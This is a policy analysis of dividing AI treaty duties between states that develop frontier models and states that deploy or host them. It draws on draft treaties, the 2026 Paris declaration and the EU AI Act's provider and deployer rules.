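# Separate treaty obligations for states that develop AI and states that deploy it

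## Who trains, hosts and imports advanced AI, and two ways to divide treaty duties

Companies in a few countries train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people almost everywhere use them. A treaty to reduce the dangers of these models would therefore bind governments with very different powers over them. The US or Chinese government could stop a dangerous model before anyone finishes training it. Most other governments can act only once a model exists, by regulating who uses it, for what purpose and on whose computers.

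Treaty lawyers call it differentiation when a treaty gives different parties different obligations. Environmental treaties have mostly differentiated by level of economic development, giving poorer countries lighter or later duties. An AI agreement could instead differentiate by what each state does, though none in force does so. It could limit development in the few states where training happens and set duties on misuse, hosting and data centers for the many states that deploy AI.

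A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer state is one where companies train frontier models, or whose companies train them elsewhere. A deployer state is one whose people, firms and agencies use or adapt models from abroad. A host state has large AI data centers on its territory, whoever owns or uses them. Developer states are also deployer states, and usually host states.

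### From chips to use

The AI supply chain begins with advanced chips, which very few firms can make. Nvidia in the United States designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each of these companies holds 80 percent or more of the world market for its step. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds the makers of the fast memory that the chips need, two in South Korea and one in the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan fit poorly into a treaty that sorts states into developers and deployers, because either could severely restrict training in much of the world, yet neither trains frontier models. Taiwan also could not easily join any treaty, because most states do not recognize it.

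A company then installs the chips in a data center, often by the tens of thousands, and trains a model on them. Training uses a very long series of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. Leading runs have lasted more than 100 days. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. A limit on development has to take effect before the file exists. After that, a government can only guard the weights or regulate their use.

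Developers decide how widely to distribute a model's weights. Under hosted access, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights, and users reach the model over the internet until the provider cuts them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's consent. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, developers offered 45 through a programming interface, and open weights without restrictions came second. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of a closed model as "maximum but currently insufficient", and of an open-weight model as "almost none", since others can retrain the published weights for malicious ends and the developer can neither monitor this nor intervene. An importing state can lose a hosted service if the foreign company withdraws it. The company cannot recall a downloaded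 model, but the government best placed to act against misuse is then usually that of the country where the downloader is.

Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve about a billion users. A large data center therefore does not by itself show whether a state hosts training or only use. Malaysia is one such host state, with two of the 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI covers, most of which are in the United States. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a classification of countries by their public cloud chips into a "Compute North" with enough for development, a "Compute South" equipped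 mainly for deployment, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant supply. This classification is based on what the hardware would permit, so it does not show which countries actually host training.

### Where the training and the chips are

The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models produced in 2025 by institutions in the United States, 35 by institutions in China and 13 by those in the rest of the world. Stanford HAI counted 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. It took its numbers in February 2026 from an Epoch AI database that keeps gaining entries, which may explain part of the difference. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI includes models that advanced the state of the art, but also models that are historically significant or highly cited, so the 13 surely overstate frontier training elsewhere. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute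 is concentrated* weighted the same database by training compute in August 2026 and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Private companies made more than nine in ten of the notable models, so a developer state's treaty duty would in practice be a duty to regulate companies.

A widely cited figure, given in the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) commentary *Capability club*, puts the two countries' combined share of computing capacity at about 90 percent. It matches Epoch AI's count of AI clusters as of May 2025, and the United Nations panel gives the same shares for the 500 largest known clusters. Two newer estimates measure other things. One, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists under October 2026, uses customs records and Chinese production data to work out which country AI chips ended up in. The other, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip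 Owners Explorer* (2026), assigns the chips to the companies that own them.

| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI clusters by location, May 2025 | about three-quarters | 15% |
| AI compute by country where it ended up, since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |

On the newest count, the two countries have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute. This does not show that concentration has fallen, because the newest count estimates all chips, while the earlier one listed only large clusters. The Chinese figures are the least certain because the count by owner omits smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third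 of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

What a treaty counts matters more than the exact percentage. A data center in Malaysia full of chips that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Any rule that divides states by role has to pick one of these measures or attach a separate duty to each.

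### Developer states and deployer states

In December 2024 Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, applied to whole countries a distinction that the EU AI Act draws between companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model at great expense, and a deployer adapts it to a particular job. They saw an oligopoly of developers in the United States and China, with a limited number of powerful models in other places such as the United Kingdom, France and the United Arab Emirates. They concluded that there were potentially just two to four genuine developer states and that most other jurisdictions were deployer states.

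They also acknowledge a gray zone of countries that host important intermediaries, or that host firms that might count as developers if they modify a model heavily enough. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data, makes these cases hard to classify. For companies, Hacker and colleagues would treat a deployer as a developer only when its fine-tuning significantly changes the risks, for instance by removing safety layers. They contrast this with a proposed Californian law that set the threshold at 10 million dollars spent on fine-tuning. A spending threshold gives legal certainty, but it misses cheap modifications that make a model much more dangerous.

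Treaty drafters would face the same choice in defining developer states, though the paper does not extend its discussion to states. If they defined them by money or compute, a country whose firms strip the safeguards from downloaded models would remain a deployer state. If they defined them by changes in risk, that country could become a developer state overnight, and other parties would have to prove what its firms had done. It may be simpler to keep classing the country as a deployer state and include a ban on removing safeguards among the deployment duties.

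*Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that deployer states can enforce their own rules against local deployers, even where they have little hope of doing so against a foreign developer. Fine-tuning and deployment resemble ordinary software work, so the paper predicts a market of many small and medium-sized firms rather than a few dominant ones. Local courts can reach those firms, and sanctions against them need no foreign cooperation. A firm that follows the rules has a reason to see that its competitors do too, so the state can rely on private lawsuits. Regulators may also find it easier to hire people who understand deployment when a few very rich companies are not bidding for the same talent.

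This market forecast holds only where deployment stays competitive, a condition Hacker and colleagues state. It fits a bank or a hospital that builds a service on a foreign model. It fits much less well when someone uses a foreign chatbot directly, because no local deployer stands between the user and the company abroad, and much AI use is of this kind. Governments also have limited capacity to enforce obligations. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology, the United Nations panel found, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

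Hacker and colleagues also accept that deployers cannot mitigate every risk of a general-purpose model. Only a handful of states are powerful enough to enforce their rules abroad, so Hacker and colleagues want deployer states to form coalitions and influence developers through international standards. Some states may try to become developers themselves, though the benefits are uncertain. If this analysis is right, deployment duties are worth having but cannot replace limits on development.

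### Differentiation by income

The best-known form of differentiation is called "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of principles on environment and development, justified it on the grounds that states had contributed differently to environmental degradation and that developed countries had more technology and money. The UN climate convention of the same year adopted the principle and listed the industrialized countries in an annex. Under its Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only countries from that group took on numerical emissions limits. China had no limit, and within about a decade it was the world's largest emitter. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the fixed split and let every party set its own target. Calling this approach "income-based" is slightly unfair, since past contribution was always part of the argument, but the lists followed development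 status and became outdated.

A more exact rule is Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A party qualifies if it is a developing country and its yearly consumption of the main controlled substances was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the protocol entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. The protocol doesn't define "developing country", so the parties agreed on a list. A qualifying party could delay its compliance with the original control measures by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs, after which it had the same obligations as other parties. For chlorofluorocarbons the gap grew to fourteen years, because developed countries moved their own deadline up to 1996 while the deadline for qualifying parties was 2010. The treaty also set up a fund to help qualifying parties comply.

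Nobody has written such a clause for AI. If a treaty copied the ten-year delay and kept the same list of countries, it would exempt China, an Article 5 party and the second-largest developer state, from a limit on frontier training for the whole period in which the limit was supposed to matter. The per-person test would also work badly for AI. Damage to the ozone layer adds up with each kilogram, so low consumption per head is a reasonable sign that a country can wait, but a single training run can produce a dangerous model however many people live in the country where it takes place.

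### Differentiation by role

A role-based treaty assigns each duty to whichever state carries out the relevant activity or has it on its territory. A state with several roles owes the duties of each. When its activities change, its duties change too, and nobody has to amend a list. Treaties on civil aviation, the arms trade and hazardous waste already work this way. But the parties need some way to know what each of them is doing, whereas a treaty that divides duties by national income can use published statistics.

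The proposal examined here applies this to AI. States where companies train frontier models would accept development limits, which are rules that cap such training or set conditions on it. All states, including developer states, would accept deployment duties covering use, misuse, hosting and data center security. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, with a narrow set of binding rules for systems that exceed 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP of training compute and also show capabilities well beyond earlier models. But Stauffacher would leave deployment rules to each state's discretion, while the proposal would make some of them international obligations. He also thinks most states will refuse any binding regime unless it gives them access to the technology, and the access part of his bargain does depend on a country's means.

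The choice between dividing treaty duties by income and dividing them by role matters because a state can be rich without training frontier models, as Germany is. Stanford HAI credits Europe with two notable models in 2025, one British and one French, so Germany had none even by that looser standard. Germany has 529 data centers of all kinds, more than any country except the United States, although Epoch AI describes its part in large AI clusters as marginal. An income rule would place Germany in the group with the heaviest duties, but a limit on frontier training would have no training there to restrict. Other countries need Germany to control misuse and secure its data centers, which are deployment duties.

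India is a lower-middle-income country and an Article 5 party under the Montreal Protocol, and it is trying to move up the AI supply chain. The government subsidizes computing power for domestic model builders, none of which has reached the frontier. The conglomerate Reliance plans to open a one-gigawatt data center at Jamnagar in 2027. Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, based only on the stated power capacity. That is slightly more than its estimate for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which is currently among the largest in the world. The project may be delayed, and the data center might not be used to train frontier models. But a ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would exempt India during the years when it might become able to train one. A role-based limit would apply from the first training run that crossed the threshold, and until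 then India would have only deployment duties.

An Indian negotiator could fairly answer that the American and Chinese companies trained their models before any limit existed, and that a seemingly neutral rule would keep latecomers behind them. Stauffacher expects the complaint that the leaders are "pulling up the ladder behind them". The strength of that complaint depends on the limit. A cap on new training runs would let the leaders keep their existing models, while safety conditions that also covered existing models would affect the leaders first.

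## Draft agreements to limit frontier training and what they ask of other states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, with commentary, to limit AI development. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, although Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

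### Caps on training, chips and research

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy ASI and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce ASI, the promise also covers activities that "materially advance" toward it. The proposal uses training compute to identify the most important of these activities. It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring by the coalition, and smaller runs need neither. The parties could change both thresholds during negotiations or later.

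The cap is below the compute that companies have already used to train some models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could lawfully repeat either run under the cap. Stauffacher's binding rules would start at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times the cap.

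People could keep using existing models, the arrangement that latecomers such as India would resent most. The two leading countries would still give up a great deal, since their companies are the ones about to train larger models, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead. These concessions would do little to satisfy a country that wants its own model.

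A cap on training is hard to check unless governments know where the chips are, so the proposal bans any concentration of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to some universities and medium-sized companies as well as AI laboratories. The time needed for a training run helps explain why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen of them take two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, and four years to reach 10^24, the cap. The owner of a permitted, unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a run above the cap would probably take too long to be practical.

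The restrictions on research are probably the most intrusive part. They respond to improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run just below the monitoring threshold could then produce a model as capable as one trained at the cap today, without needing approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

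The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances toward ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they propose that governments interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

Article I of the agreement allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them, and parties would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. If a project went ahead anyway, parties would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting it. Article XI provides a dispute procedure intended to reduce unnecessary "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

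### The duties of a state that trains nothing

The draft borrows its preamble from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties. The NPT sets different obligations for states with different roles. Its first article forbids states with nuclear weapons from transferring them or helping others acquire them. Article I of the AI draft begins with "Each Party" and does not divide states by role. Scher and colleagues want a stronger commitment than the NPT's because they think even a single ASI, built anywhere, would be too many.

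A state with no AI developers would therefore owe the same duties as the United States. The table shows how each duty would apply to such a state, with the burdens inferred from what the duty would require.

| Duty in the draft | Effect on a state without frontier training | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit ASI development | A new law that applies to nobody at first | Small |
| No training above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | Some universities and start-ups need approval | Staff to handle applications, and delays |
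| No more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities | The government finds larger clusters and admits inspectors or has the chips moved | High for host states, low for others |
| Restrictions on research | Some computer scientists change topics | Lost research more than public money |
| No AI chips for non-parties | Customs officers check exports and re-exports | High for trading hubs |
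| Assist, or do not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development outside the treaty | The government at least tolerates pressure on a non-party, perhaps a neighbor | Mostly diplomatic |

The duties are the same for every state, but the burden of meeting them depends heavily on whether a state hosts large data centers. A country without them would have few chips to find, while Malaysia would have to arrange inspections of its large sites. A rich country with few chips could have a lighter burden than a poorer one with many, so the burden would already depend more on a state's role than on its income.

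In return, parties could keep using existing AI and could operate chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, much as the Gulf chip deals exchange chips for security commitments. The main benefit would be protection from a danger that a small state cannot reduce alone. But if the United States and China stop frontier training, a small state would get most of that protection whether it joins or not. It would have good reason to stay out and avoid the agreement's burdens, so denying chips to non-parties is a central part of the bargain.

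Small parties would have little control over the rules. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could be added. Scher and colleagues limit the number of governments that must agree to a change so that the coalition can react quickly. Two governments could therefore lower a threshold and create new duties for every other party. A deployer state might accept this in an emergency, but it would be strange to accept it for decades.

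A later agreement could also require more of these states. The proposal concentrates on training because it assumes that frontier training will stop before anyone has produced a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. Much of that work would fall to deployer and host states.

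### Whether a holdout could shelter banned training

Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, even some reluctant ones, with sanctions available where benefits are not enough. They still list countries outside the agreement among the main threats to it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would fail when the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. These figures from 2025 are rough, but if they are close to right, a treaty between only the two main developer states would work only temporarily.

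A holdout could shelter a banned run more easily if the cap were low. With the same assumption about chip speed, a 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP takes about 230 H100s, which cost about $7 million at 2025 prices. Nearly any government and many private groups could afford that. At 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range, a run of the same length takes about 23,000 chips, which cost about $700 million before buildings and electricity. Exporting countries would be much more likely to notice an order of that size. A treaty for developer states alone therefore looks close to useless unless the cap is high enough to make such large orders necessary, in which case it looks conceivable.

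As a developer state, the United States would still be responsible for an American company that moved a training run to a country outside the treaty, but it would have less control over engineers who resigned and founded a new company there. Near-universal membership would not completely solve this problem. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea did so after leaving it.

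This objection is serious against a treaty with a closed list of developer states, but much weaker against separate duties for developers and deployers. If all states join a role-based treaty, the training limit applies to any large run, wherever it takes place. Members' hosting duties would include declaring and securing large chip clusters, so a country without any would have almost nothing to do. A role-based treaty would need export controls for states that refused to join, just as the uniform one does.

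### Oversight instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Developers could continue to train above a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine each developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

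Deployer states would have fewer duties under such a treaty, since the oversight applies to large training runs, but they might have more influence. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. A Singaporean institute might thus take part in a decision to pause an American training run, which Washington seems unlikely to accept easily. The Executive Council, by contrast, would begin with only the two leading developer states. China was not on the list of those with institutes, so the network would have to grow before it could oversee both leading developers.

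A conditional treaty also needs reliable tests, which evaluators do not yet have. The UK institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, adds that a model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Governments could therefore argue for months over whether a result justified a pause. Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft treaty would make developers prove that their models are safe, but this would not make the tests any better. A fixed cap avoids these disputes, though it bans harmless models along with dangerous ones.

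The threshold also determines which states count as developers. The international proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review would regulate training starting at 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) or 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Sixteen H100s would reach the lowest of these in about a day and a half. At that level, almost any country with a well-equipped university could become a developer state, and the distinction between developer and deployer states would mean very little. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP or more, the number of developer states might stay close to the two to four that Hacker and colleagues counted.

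Most drafters expect to revise their thresholds as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this, and Heim and Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. Each time the parties lowered the threshold, some deployer states could become developer states even though nothing in those countries had changed. A role-based treaty would probably have to give these states notice and time to set up a regulator.

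Some of the proposals in the review go further and reserve the largest permitted runs for a joint international laboratory. Bilge's proposal would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for the laboratory and prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil's would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP. No state would then train the most capable models on its own. Developer and deployer states would instead dispute who runs the laboratory and who may use its models.

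### The Paris declaration

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these drafts would require. On 9 November 2026, several of them joined AI companies in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It builds on earlier initiatives, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" and a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI in September. The Paris Call is a diplomatic statement with no cap on training. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and better sharing of information about serious incidents.

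Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), all actors bear responsibility "based on their role in this ecosystem". Developers of frontier models commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They also promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Governments recognize that the law must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and commit to secure channels for whistleblowers.

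The declaration thus separates companies from governments, but it does not separate developer states from deployer states. France, home of the developer Mistral AI, makes the same commitments as Bahrain. The declaration also has no separate list of commitments for companies that deploy models or operate data centers, although all signatories commit to complying with safety standards throughout a model's life. It leaves a gap in deployment duties around "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try this, but the passage on it addresses developers and asks them only to acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it. The promised shutdown mechanisms would not work on downloaded copies either.

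The official lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organizations and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The three additional states may have signed late, since the declaration remained open to new endorsements. Alternatively, the Dutch list may have counted attendees as signatories, because its nine states are exactly France and the eight others whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to a French communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas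 para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Only the six states that appear on both lists are certain to have signed.

The texts also differ on one point of substance. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas where the participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. This may be a drafting accident, but verification is the part of any AI agreement that would require governments and companies to give up the most secrecy.

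Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, however. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

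The companies' commitments are weaker because the two main developer states are absent. The Paris declaration places safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities". For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the obvious authority is the US government, which has made no commitments. Scher and colleagues plan for an early stage of transparency and confidence-building before any caps. The declaration somewhat resembles that stage, but it lacks the two governments they expect to lead.

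## The EU AI Act's split between providers and deployers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), known as the AI Act, gives one set of duties to companies and public bodies that supply AI and another to those that use it. It applies directly in all 27 member states. Hacker and colleagues took their distinction between developer and deployer states from the Act.

### What each role owes

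The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is the finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may contain a model that someone else trained. An organization can therefore be the provider of a system without being the provider of the model inside it.

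The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

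| | Provider of a general-purpose model (Articles 53 and 55) | Provider of a high-risk system (mainly Article 16) | Deployer of a high-risk system (Articles 26 and 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release or use | Document training and testing. With systemic risk: evaluate the model and reduce the risks | Assess conformity with the Act, run a quality management system, register the system | Public bodies and some private firms assess the effects on fundamental rights |
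| Information for others | Capabilities and limits, for firms that build on the model; a public summary of training content | Instructions for deployers | Notice to workers and to people affected by decisions |
| During use | With systemic risk: protect the model and its infrastructure against attack and theft | Keep logs and correct faults | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months |
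| After a serious incident | With systemic risk: report to the EU's AI Office | Report to the national authority | Tell the provider first, then the authority |

A treaty would need duties for two groups that this scheme leaves out. People who use a chatbot privately are not deployers, so criminal law mostly covers their misuse. The scheme also omits companies that only rent out computers. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in Article 3, including importers and distributors, but none of them is a data center operator. The Act therefore offers little help in writing duties for states that host data centers.

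### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

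The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, defines this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale may be enough. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these rules, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

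Article 25 covers systems, and the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. In 2024, Hacker and colleagues described two possible readings. The first relied on a passage in the preamble that seemed to treat anyone who fine-tuned a model, however slightly, as a provider. They preferred the second, which drew an analogy with Article 25 and asked whether the modification significantly changed the risk.

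Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company or person that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider also takes on the Article 55 duties.

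The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. It accepts that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The test has the same weakness as the proposed Californian spending threshold. Abliteration takes almost no training compute, so it would never meet the one-third criterion, though the Commission could still invoke its general standard. The test also allows very large modifications to the largest models. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, someone could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion. That is three times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a newly trained model, and it would take about 7,000 H100s running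 for 100 days.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behavior instead. This looks closer to what a safety treaty needs, but somebody would have to test the model before and after the modification. A compute test could be enough for a treaty that separately banned the removal of safeguards, if the threshold were a fixed amount of compute rather than a fraction.

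### A health ministry fine-tunes an open-weight model

Suppose the health ministry of an EU country downloads an open-weight model to assess applications for publicly funded home care. The model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The ministry fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of past decisions and guidance.

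For many language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives:

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- The ministry's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The ministry does not become the provider of the model, because its fine-tuning is below the compute threshold by a factor of 5,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, eight H100s would finish the fine-tuning in about 29 hours but would need more than 16 years to reach the threshold. If the ministry did not know how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the fine-tuning would still be below it by a factor of about 80.

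The ministry becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and the ministry has built such a system and put it into service for its own use. It would be the provider however much it had fine-tuned the model, even if it had only written instructions for an unmodified one. The ministry is also the deployer, so it owes the duties in both of the table's high-risk columns. The Act lets the provider of this kind of system carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

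The ministry may have to do all this with little information. The original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so if its license is free and open-source and the required details are public, its developer need not prepare documentation for those who build on it. The Act also calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it, and the amended exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The ministry therefore seems to need an agreement with a developer that may not know the ministry is using its model.

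The result could change if the ministry fine-tuned a model hosted on the developer's servers. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so the developer might count as the modifier even though the ministry chose the data.

### Foreign providers and dates of enforcement

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of systems whose output people use in the EU. A foreign provider must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before supplying a general-purpose model there. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk need not appoint one. The representative keeps the documentation and responds to the AI Office. This gives regulators a contact in the EU, but the provider may have no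 assets there to seize.

A foreign developer can also clearly exclude its model from the EU market. If another company still builds the model into a product sold there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a company that the EU can reach but that may know much less about the model than its developer does.

The Act does not limit development itself. It would not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model in California, as long as the company did not supply the model to Europeans or use it to serve them or affect their rights. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A treaty against catastrophic risks could hardly exclude those systems, since governments might be the ones most interested in dangerous models.

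The Omnibus postponed much of the Act, and its duties now start on very different dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulation that causes significant harm |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
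| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reported that the AI Office expected its technical dialogues with companies to intensify after that date.

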